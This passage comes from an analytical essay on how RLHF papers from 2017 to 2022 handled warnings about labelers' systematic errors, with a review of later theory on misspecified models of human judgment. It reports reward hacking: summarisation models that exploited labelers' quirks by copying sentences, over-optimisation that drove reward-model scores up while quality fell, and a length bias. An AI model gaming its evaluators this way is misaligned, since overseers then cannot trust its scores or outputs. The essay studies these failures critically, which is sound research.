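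Omitting the term may well have been harmless. It matters most when the reward model is nearly certain, which should be rare for summaries because labelers disagree about them so often. Where the plain formula gives 73%, about how often labelers agreed with researchers in 2020, the term lowers the figure to 71%. This small effect would have been a respectable reason to drop the term, but the published papers give no reason for its removal.

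### The smart copiers

For the style tasks, 5,000 judgments were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 judgments produced no clear improvement.

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on 60,000 human judgments and got what they call "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, but had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred these copies to the human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred the output of a trivial program that copies the first three sentences of a text to the models' summaries.

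One advantage of copying was that more of the summaries were accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), attributes the copying to the instructions, which it says only asked labelers to ensure accuracy. The instructions in the paper asked for somewhat more, including that a summary be useful and state the important points. Ziegler and colleagues also considered the instructions an incomplete explanation. Labelers who weren't told to penalise copying might let it pass, but that doesn't explain why they preferred it to summaries written by people. The researchers concluded that the labelers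 were evaluating something other than the intended quality. They suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences because that is a quick way to check accuracy.

If so, this was the kind of systematic mistake that the 2017 paper had left out and the 10% term does not cover. The KL penalty didn't prevent the copying either, because the original GPT-2 already copied some of the time and copied sentences are fluent. The judgments can't show whether the labelers were taking a shortcut or truly liked copies. The researchers noticed the problem because they looked at the summaries and knew what they had wanted.

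Ziegler and colleagues concluded from this that, in general, evaluating a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it "is perilous", because good marks show only that the model has learned to satisfy those labelers, and training rewards it for exploiting quirks in how they work. The 2017 paper omitted this objection. Ziegler and colleagues present it as a lesson from their own experiment, without citing the earlier research on people's systematic errors. They still relied on such evaluations for their main results, but they published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

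Labelers and researchers disagreed more often than not about which of four answers was best. Two researchers chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's main text reports 38% agreement between researchers and labelers for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and lists 38% and 46% as agreement among labelers, so the figures in the text probably come from the wrong row. In either version, agreement between researchers and labelers was much closer to chance than agreement between two researchers.

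"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" argues that collecting more judgments and averaging them would probably not resolve disagreement among labelers. A summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but clumsy, and honest people weigh these faults differently. The paper suggests asking labelers to describe a problem or propose a correction instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are faults. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" lists similar ideas as future work but keeps to comparisons.

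### From continuous feedback to batches

The 2017 paper had concluded that feedback must continue while the system learns. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on text by comparing feedback collected throughout training (online) with feedback collected only on the original model's answers (offline). Online feedback made no difference on the style tasks. Labelers preferred the online version's summaries 65% of the time for news articles and, for Reddit posts, either 71% of the time (the paper's introduction) or 64% (its results table). They caution that a similar advantage on an automatic score could be largely noise, since training runs varied a great deal and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

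They nevertheless recommended giving up continuous feedback. A fault in any part of the system stopped everything, and they could hardly work on one part at a time. Quality control was also harder. By the time Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, had identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's judgments. They proposed collecting judgments in batches instead. They would train a reward model on one batch, freeze it, train the policy against it, and then collect the next batch on the new policy's answers. They cited a study of simulated dialogue in which batches had worked about as well as continuous feedback.

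One accident also showed the limits of keeping people in the loop. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. Labelers followed the instructions, and their low ratings made the model worse. They could spot the bad behaviour, as DeepMind's researchers had promised in 2017, but they could respond only with ratings. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

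Stiennon and colleagues collected all their comparisons in batches. They call this "offline", but they kept collecting judgments on newer models, unlike in the procedure that failed in Pong. Of their roughly 65,000 comparisons, more than 8,000 were between two summaries by the same model after reinforcement learning. There were good arguments for using batches, but they did not compare batches with continuous feedback on their task. Their choice of which models to sample was less well supported. They write that they had no systematic plan and did what seemed best at the time.

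### Training the labelers

Collecting data in batches gave the researchers time to work with the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired labelers, paid them to practise, and showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls, and dismissed the labelers who did worst. Labelers wrote down how they understood each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

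On one set of comparisons, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are far higher than those from 2019, partly because guessing between two options gives 50% agreement. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, from about 47 to 46, while agreement between labelers and researchers rose from between 17 and 28 to 54. The labelers' training therefore probably worked, although the two sets of comparisons may not have been equally hard. Across all the training data, the team estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

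The new models also copied less, but better labelers may not be the reason. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that such a start reduced copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even with the old labelers. The 2020 team changed the starting point, model size and labeler training all at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

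High agreement between labelers and researchers also means that the researchers' preferences are the ones that count. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They defend this for summaries, where deciding what is good is fairly straightforward, but say it would probably be inappropriate for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they write, the people affected should help to define good behaviour and work as labelers. This is a clear advance on the 2017 paper, which did not consider conflicting wishes. It also sets a condition for anyone extending the method to general questions.

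The third objection missing in 2017, that people's standards depend on the learner, also came up in practice. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted as labelers got used to the changing model's output. MacGlashan and colleagues had shown much the same with their virtual dogs, but the 2019 paper doesn't cite them. It gives the drift as one reason for preferring comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues worried that even comparisons might drift as labelers gained experience, so they kept asking labelers to compare a fixed model's summaries with the human-written ones. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

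### Optimising too hard

Even a reward model trained on careful judgments only approximates them. To find out how far they could rely on their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues froze an earlier version and trained a series of summarization models against it, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more, labelers rated them lower while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the over-optimised models had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the two models in the main results. The KL penalty is the best-supported addition of the period because it had a stated purpose and was backed by a test of what happens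 when it is too weak. Later researchers measured the same pattern in more detail.

Labelers were the judges in this experiment, so it could show where the reward model disagreed with them but not where they were wrong. The reward models also had a milder bias towards long summaries, within the range treated as safe in the experiment. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the people whose posts they summarised, and length explains about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only by imitation.

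Stiennon and colleagues don't explain why they set $\beta$ at 0.05. They could not have used the reward model's scores to decide how far to optimize, since the scores keep rising after the summaries have begun to get worse. To find where that decline begins, a team has to have people judge the summaries again.

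## Did the instruction-tuning papers carry the warnings forward?

Someone who compares two summaries of a Reddit post can check them against the post. But summaries made up only about 4% of what customers asked for from GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Customers also asked for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas and answers to questions on any subject. Training a model to follow such requests, known as instruction tuning, took RLHF well beyond the narrow tasks for which Christiano had thought a simple error model was good enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to produce the models it called InstructGPT.

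### Forty labelers and three sets of prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. The training had three steps:

1. Demonstrations. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Nearly nine in ten of these prompts also came from labelers, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older models.
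2. Comparisons. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first step practised on about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and a KL penalty kept it close to where it had started.

If a labeler ranks $K$ answers, the ranking contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The penalty for each ranking is

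$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, except for the division, which gives every ranking the same weight. It also lacks the 2017 allowance for labelers sometimes choosing at random. Ouyang and colleagues had first shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from one ranking are closely related. Mistakes in a ranking are related too. A labeler who wrongly puts the worst of nine answers first gets eight pairs wrong, and the formula treats these as eight separate judgments. To save money, the team usually had only one labeler rank each set of answers, so no other ranking could offset the mistake.

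Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and his co-authors list this first among their lessons for alignment research, so they carried forward in full the 2017 team's main argument, that human feedback is affordable.

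### Whose preferences the model follows

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with human values in general. They give details in a section on whom the model is aligned to. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers supplied the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of their own users, for example if a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

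"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" also goes further than the earlier papers by saying that no one can train a system that is aligned with everyone's preferences at once. It says the average preference may not be the right target where people disagree, and suggests giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. It also suggests training models that can follow the preferences of different groups, though such models might still affect people outside those groups.

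In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues said that on tasks where people disagree about good behaviour, the people affected should help to define it and work as labelers. InstructGPT was the first of OpenAI's models in this line to face such tasks on a large scale, and its makers did not meet that condition. They used a screening test to find labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so a few people had to judge on behalf of many. Ouyang and his co-authors concede that the group was not representative, and explain that they kept it small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few full-time workers. That explains why there were only 40 labelers, but not why they came from so few places. The paper also admits that most answers had only one judge, so the team could not see which requests the labelers disagreed about.

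### Mistakes that labelers share

Systematic mistakes get much less space. In the clearest case, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that nobody could accurately predict this because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty, so labelers may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too.

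If this explanation is right, all the labelers had the same bias for the same reason, much as the labelers in 2019 may have favoured copied sentences because copies are easy to check. The proposed remedy is to have people look for the model's failures and add them to the training data. But this would help only if labelers judged the new examples differently, since labelers who still believed that hedging was good would go on rewarding it.

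The team did test Ziegler and colleagues' warning that a model may only have learned to please the people who trained it. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The team also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from.

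This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it is little help in detecting mistakes that most people make. If nearly everyone finds a fluent, confident falsehood convincing, the new labelers will prefer it too, and the reward model will predict their choice correctly. The new labelers also came from the same two companies as the original ones.

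InstructGPT's labelers could also go wrong by misjudging what the user wanted. Labelers in 2017 had a written description of the goal, but InstructGPT's labelers had to infer it from a stranger's prompt. Inferring what people want from what they do is the original problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the labelers solved it by intuition, probably better than any algorithm available in 2017 could have. But the reward model was trained as if their guesses were the user's actual wishes. Ouyang and his co-authors acknowledge that the two could differ. They told labelers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and labelers marked about 8% of the prompts in the comparison data as ambiguous.

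One mismatch between training and evaluation was intentional. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned priorities that the researchers knew were not their own. They explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left to future work. This was clearly a deliberate bet. They report that InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, which they call perhaps its greatest limitation, and that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

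### Feedback on an earlier model

Christiano and colleagues concluded from a 2017 experiment that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns. Ouyang and colleagues mention this only as an option, writing that the second and third steps of their method "can be iterated continuously", with labelers comparing answers from the latest model. In practice, most of their comparisons used answers from models trained only on demonstrations, and some used answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. They don't give the proportions or explain the choice, and their main text doesn't mention the 2017 experiment.

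This choice has a reasonable defence. The Pong agent's early clips showed random play, which was little like its later play. InstructGPT could already answer questions when reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty kept its later answers fairly similar to those the labelers had seen. But the summarization models of 2019 also had a KL penalty, and continuing feedback still seemed to improve them. That result was too noisy to settle whether continuing feedback would have helped InstructGPT, and Ouyang and his co-authors did not run their own comparison.

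A newer warning, about over-optimising the reward model, did survive. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes the KL penalty as a way to reduce this failure, which Stiennon and colleagues had measured. Reinforcement learning had also made the model worse at some standard language tests. A stronger penalty never fully restored those skills, and it lowered the reward considerably. Mixing some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the training worked better.

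Researchers at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, kept closer to the 2017 advice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human judgments. Two of their co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had also co-written the 2017 paper. Someone who learned the method only from the InstructGPT paper would hardly have noticed the advice about continuing feedback.

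### What labelers could not judge

The InstructGPT team defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. It took this definition from another Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. Amanda Askell co-wrote both that paper and the InstructGPT paper, and had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in between.

Labelers could not judge honesty or harmlessness directly. Judging a model's honesty requires comparing what it writes with what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues could not see its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, and remark that their measurements capture only a small part of it. For harm, they first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether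 an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

The InstructGPT team had found that consequences are hard to evaluate, a difficulty Christiano says he had expected since 2015. Asking labelers narrower questions was sensible, since they could at least answer them, but a model's answer can pass every one of these checks and still do harm. For example, it can give bad advice in polite language. Labelers also had a box to tick for harmful advice, but they could use it only if they recognised the advice as bad.

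Labelers also skipped tasks that required expertise they didn't have. Customers could still ask the model to do those tasks, so its behaviour there depended on how well it generalised from others. There was some encouraging evidence, since InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. Ouyang and his co-authors say that researchers need to find out whether such generalisation keeps up as models become more capable, and refer readers to a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. That report, subtitled "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", is about the problem that the robot hand had posed in 2017, but they don't mention this in the sentence that cites it.

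"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" discusses the limits of human judgment mainly as a future problem. It describes RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems, and it lists as a disadvantage that researchers working on current models don't face the problems that arise only with such systems. It mentions OpenAI's research on summarising whole books as an example of work where people find the output hard to evaluate. But a labeler who skips a question about tax law already can't evaluate the answer, even though no superhuman system is involved.

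### Five warnings in four papers

The table shows how the main papers treat five warnings. "Restated" means that a paper makes a similar point in different words, without presenting it as an earlier warning.

| Warning | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make systematic mistakes | Absent | Restated: some labelers may look for copied sentences | Repeated from 2019, and treated as a lack of agreement with researchers | Restated: instructions may have led labelers to reward hedging |
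| The right judgment can be unclear | Labelers can answer "can't tell" | Stated: a summary has several qualities to weigh up | Repeated: comparisons are difficult and subjective | Restated: the user's intention may be unclear |
| Raters want different things | Absent, apart from a remark on inconsistent contractors | Stated: honest people disagree about which fault is worst | Extended: affected groups should help define good behaviour | Repeated at length |
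| Feedback must continue during training | Stated, with an experiment | Tested, then replaced by a plan for batches | Batches that include newer models | Restated as an option that the team used little |
| People cannot evaluate everything | Only in details, such as torque that labelers can't see | Restated as a reason to develop debate and amplification | Stated as a main interest for future work | Restated, mostly as a problem for future systems |

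The warning about differing raters grew from almost nothing into a section of its own. The warning about systematic mistakes is missing from the 2017 paper and first appears in 2019, when the researchers saw such mistakes in their own results.

In 2020, a labeler's mistake came to mean any departure from what the researchers would have chosen. Stiennon and colleagues quote the 2019 finding that labelers had judged something other than the intended quality, and they respond by training labelers to agree with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues likewise chose labelers partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. This definition covers careless work and shortcuts such as looking for copied sentences, but not mistakes that the researchers make too. The researchers could judge summaries of Reddit posts well enough, but there is less reason to trust their judgment on every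 subject that customers might ask about.

The reference lists show a sharper break. The 2017 column refers to the longer version of that paper.

| Earlier work | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell on IRL (2000) | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman on biased people (2015) | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Cooperative IRL (2016) | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
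| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| MacGlashan and colleagues on trainers' feedback (2017) | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Armstrong and Mindermann on irrational agents (December 2017) | Not yet published | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Leike and colleagues on reward modelling (2018) | Not yet published | Cited | Cited | Cited |

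The 2020 paper comes closest to being an exception. Stiennon and colleagues cite a study by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan that offers a single framework for many kinds of human feedback. Dragan also co-wrote the cooperative IRL paper. But they cite the study only as one of several examples of feedback other than comparisons, and it does not appear in the 2022 list. Ouyang and his co-authors trace RLHF back to simulated robots and Atari games, which is correct as a history of the algorithm. The 2017 paper they reference cites Ng and Russell, but not the research on biased people.

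Of the works in the table, only the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues is cited in all three language papers. Ouyang and colleagues adopt its goal of making models act as their users intend, but their main text does not repeat its assumptions that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough and that evaluating behavior is easier than producing it.

### Who was still there

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes how the work passed from one group to the next. He wanted to apply the method to language models from the start, but a prototype he tried with Alec Radford in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, hoped to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving started the larger team that produced the 2019 paper. When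 he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method for the 2020 paper until it seemed ready for use in products.

Some of the team then began applying the method to products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Others studied tasks whose results people need AI help to judge, which led to the research on summarising books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over. The first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, reached customers as a test version at about the same time.

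The leadership changed several times in about three years, but some of the authors stayed the same, so the word "handoff" fits the leadership better than the authors. Christiano co-wrote all four papers. Leike co-wrote the first and was one of the two team leads for the last. Two other InstructGPT authors had also helped write the older warnings. Alex Ray co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the robot hand, and John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

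Owain Evans was also still in touch with the team. Ouyang and colleagues thank him and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that an automatic scoring method had exaggerated their model's gains on TruthfulQA. Evans and Lin had helped to create this test, which measures how far language models repeat falsehoods that people believe. Evans was a leading researcher on human error, but the 2022 paper still did not cite his work on human error in the data from which such models learn.

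At least one person on the InstructGPT team therefore very likely knew of the older objections. But 15 of the 20 authors had not co-written any of the three earlier papers. They could have learned about systematic mistakes from colleagues or from the discussion of copying in the 2019 paper. The record doesn't show whether they had those conversations. Christiano, who had written most about the problem, had left OpenAI about a year before the paper appeared.

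Some of what is missing from the InstructGPT paper is also missing because a different group at OpenAI, the one that studied book summaries, continued the research on the limits of human judgment. Taken alone, the InstructGPT paper therefore makes the company look more forgetful than it was. But outsiders who wanted to build a similar assistant had more reason to study that paper than the one about books. Anthropic's work was not an outside check either, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka declined to count the company as an independent case for this reason.

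### Representation and error

By 2022, the discussion was far more about whose preferences a model follows than about whether people judge correctly. The 2017 paper had never raised the older objection that people may misjudge, so concerns about fairness did not push it out. Those concerns were also reasonable, because customers' requests sometimes touched on controversial subjects, where there was no single written goal like the one given to labelers watching a simulated robot.

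The two problems need different remedies, and a team that works only on representation can miss the errors that labelers share. Suppose OpenAI had recruited labelers from every country in proportion to its population. They would have disagreed more about politics and humour, and the team could have learned from those disagreements. But if they were all inclined to trust a well-written false answer, they would have agreed on it, and their agreement would have looked like a sign of good data. Ouyang and his co-authors call an agreement rate of about 73% "quite high" when they discuss data quality, and later cite the same rate as evidence that labelers disagree on many examples, but the rate doesn't measure how often the labelers were right.

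The older objection does come up briefly in the section on open questions. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning a system with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are what people's choices suggest they want, and ideal preferences are roughly what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Evans and Steinhardt had written about the gap between the two. Ouyang and colleagues write that they used the user's inferred intention "for simplicity", and that the question needs more research.

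## Did it matter to model people as noisy judges of a single reward?

InstructGPT's reward model used essentially the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had applied to clips of robots. The formula assumes that a labeler adds up the reward in each sample, picks the sample with the higher total except for random mistakes, and wants the same things as every other labeler. The teams that used it gave few reasons for these assumptions. Researchers have since examined them by running experiments with people and by proving how far a wrong assumption can distort the reward.

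### What people judge in a clip

One of the NIPS reviewers had suspected in 2017 that labelers care about where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues turned this suspicion into a rival formula. They replaced a clip's summed reward with its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Where nothing depends on chance, the regret of clip A is

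$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R(A) + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $R(A)$ is the summed reward, as before, and $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible play would earn from a given situation onwards. A clip of perfect play has zero regret.

Suppose a robot on a grid loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, and starts five steps away, so that $V^*(\text{start})$ is −5. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. It loses two points in each clip, so a formula based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But clip A ends three steps from the goal and clip B ends seven steps away. The regret of A is therefore −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Knox and his co-authors put regret into the same exponential rule, with lower regret counting as better, and the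 rule predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

The two formulas can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. One clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the second car loses points within its clip, so summed reward favours the car about to crash.

To test which formula describes people better, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50 and hitting a sheep cost \$50, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward, but neither predicted them very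 well. The average penalty for inaccurate predictions was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the formulas gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54% and 57%.

The difference had some effect on what the van learned. With batches of 18 to 90 judgments, the regret formula produced near-perfect driving more often. With batches of about 180 or more, both formulas always did, though the regret formula was usually slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the judgments specifically to help summed reward. Without those judgments, a van trained on summed reward did worse than one that moved at random.

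These people knew exactly what each event was worth before they judged anything. The experiment therefore measures how people turn a known goal into choices, and provides little evidence about people who are mistaken about the goal or about what they see. The regret formula requires labelers to recognise the best available behaviour, which the researchers concede is less realistic where people have less expertise. It also still assumes that people make random errors and judge by a single reward function.

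For language models, the choice between regret and summed reward often makes no difference. Knox and his co-authors show that the two give the same predictions when both samples start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two finished answers to one prompt meet these conditions, but replies in the middle of a long conversation don't. If the algorithm treats each of those replies as a complete task, the comparisons contain no information about how much a reply's later benefits should count.

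### Why the wrong formula can still work

Mostly the same researchers then asked why summed reward tends to work so well when it describes people's preferences so poorly. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, they suppose that people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that number as the reward.

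In the grid example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. The true reward is −1 for every step, but a robot that maximizes the 0 and −2 rewards still goes straight to the goal, since the best action in every situation earns 0 and every other action loses points. The robot may even learn faster than with the true rewards, because it finds out immediately whether a step was good.

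This reassurance depends on the best action in every situation getting exactly zero, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot guarantee. Adding 2 to the number for every step doesn't change the predictions of which clip people will prefer. But a step towards the goal now earns 2 and a step away earns 0, so a robot that walks back and forth forever collects 2 points on every round trip and has no reason to finish. The researchers found that the harm from errors in the learned numbers depends on loops like this one, in which an agent can return to where it started with a net gain in points.

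A constant shift in reward doesn't change which policy is best if the task never ends, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists such shifts as harmless in that setting. But in grid tasks that an agent can finish early, Knox and colleagues report that summed reward performed catastrophically, with both human and simulated judgments, until they added a workaround. The shift argument still defends the simple formula in the main uses of early RLHF, which either had no early endings or gave each answer a single reward.

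### How far a small error can spread

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward or a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that either can happen in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They studied demonstrations, as in IRL, and measured how far the assumed model of a person's behaviour was from the true one.

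Their negative result comes from a constructed example. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether they like high or low numbers. An observer with a model of how $\theta$ affects the choice sees the person pick 0.9 and concludes that they like high numbers. Now suppose that people who like very low numbers have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is small enough, the quirk hardly changes their behaviour, so the observer's model is almost right. But the one choice the observer saw came from that interval, so the conclusion is almost as wrong as it could be.

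Hong and her co-authors don't expect people to have such quirks at exactly the points where someone happens to be watching. They therefore looked for conditions that exclude them. The main one is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that increasing a reward never makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should never turn them towards vanilla. Under this condition,

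$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the human model}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model then halves the largest possible error in the reward.

Experiments also found that better models of human behaviour reduced errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated people who were shortsighted or who overestimated their control over their movements on a slippery grid. Ten real people also tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Assuming nearly perfect piloting led to errors in inferring where the landing pad was, and these errors shrank as the researchers mixed more of the real human behaviour into the model.

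This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number to infer, such as the pad's position. The researchers could also improve their model by mixing in a program that imitated the pilots. That is harder for someone who wants to learn an unknown reward in a new setting, because copying what people do doesn't reveal which parts are mistakes. The condition is also hard to check, because it has to hold for people's real behaviour.

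Skalse and Abate asked a less demanding question, whether the best policy under the inferred reward is at least also best under the true one. With the usual IRL model of noisy choice, it is as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every situation, however they distribute their mistakes among the others. This condition allows for many human mistakes, but not those of a smoker who wants to quit and still smokes every day. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, the model may be wrong only about how noisy the person is. That stricter standard matters for RLHF because the KL penalty is meant to stop training short of the policy with the highest reward.

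In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate also proved that the standard models fail if they assume even a slightly wrong discount rate. An arbitrarily small mistake about the rate can produce an error of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct rate would still give a nearly correct reward.

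This is because one can add large bonuses to a reward function without affecting a particular person's behaviour. Suppose the person values reward at each step 1% less than at the step before. A bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it can cancel exactly at that rate, but not at any other. If the bonus is 10,000 points and the observer assumes 2% instead of 1%, about 100 points are left over, far more than ordinary rewards of a point or two.

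Few people's wishes include enormous bonuses that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. They also fairly criticise the more optimistic theorem, in which Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues also measured the distance between two reward functions by their numbers, but functions with very similar numbers can still lead to opposite behaviour.

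These theorems apply to RLHF only in part. Someone comparing two finished answers doesn't demonstrate anything step by step, so the reward model needs no assumption about their discount rate. But RLHF does share a more general weakness. People who barely prefer one thing to another behave almost as if they had the opposite preference, so a small bias can reverse what an algorithm infers. Suppose labelers would choose an accurate answer over a longer, less accurate one 51% of the time, and a slight taste for length lowers this to 49%. Although the error in the human model is tiny, the reward model now scores the longer answer higher, and reinforcement learning will push towards it.

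### Pooling people who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that RLHF can be unsafe even when most people choose the better option in every pair. The paper studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, including who the labeler is, what instructions they had, and what mood or misconception influenced them.

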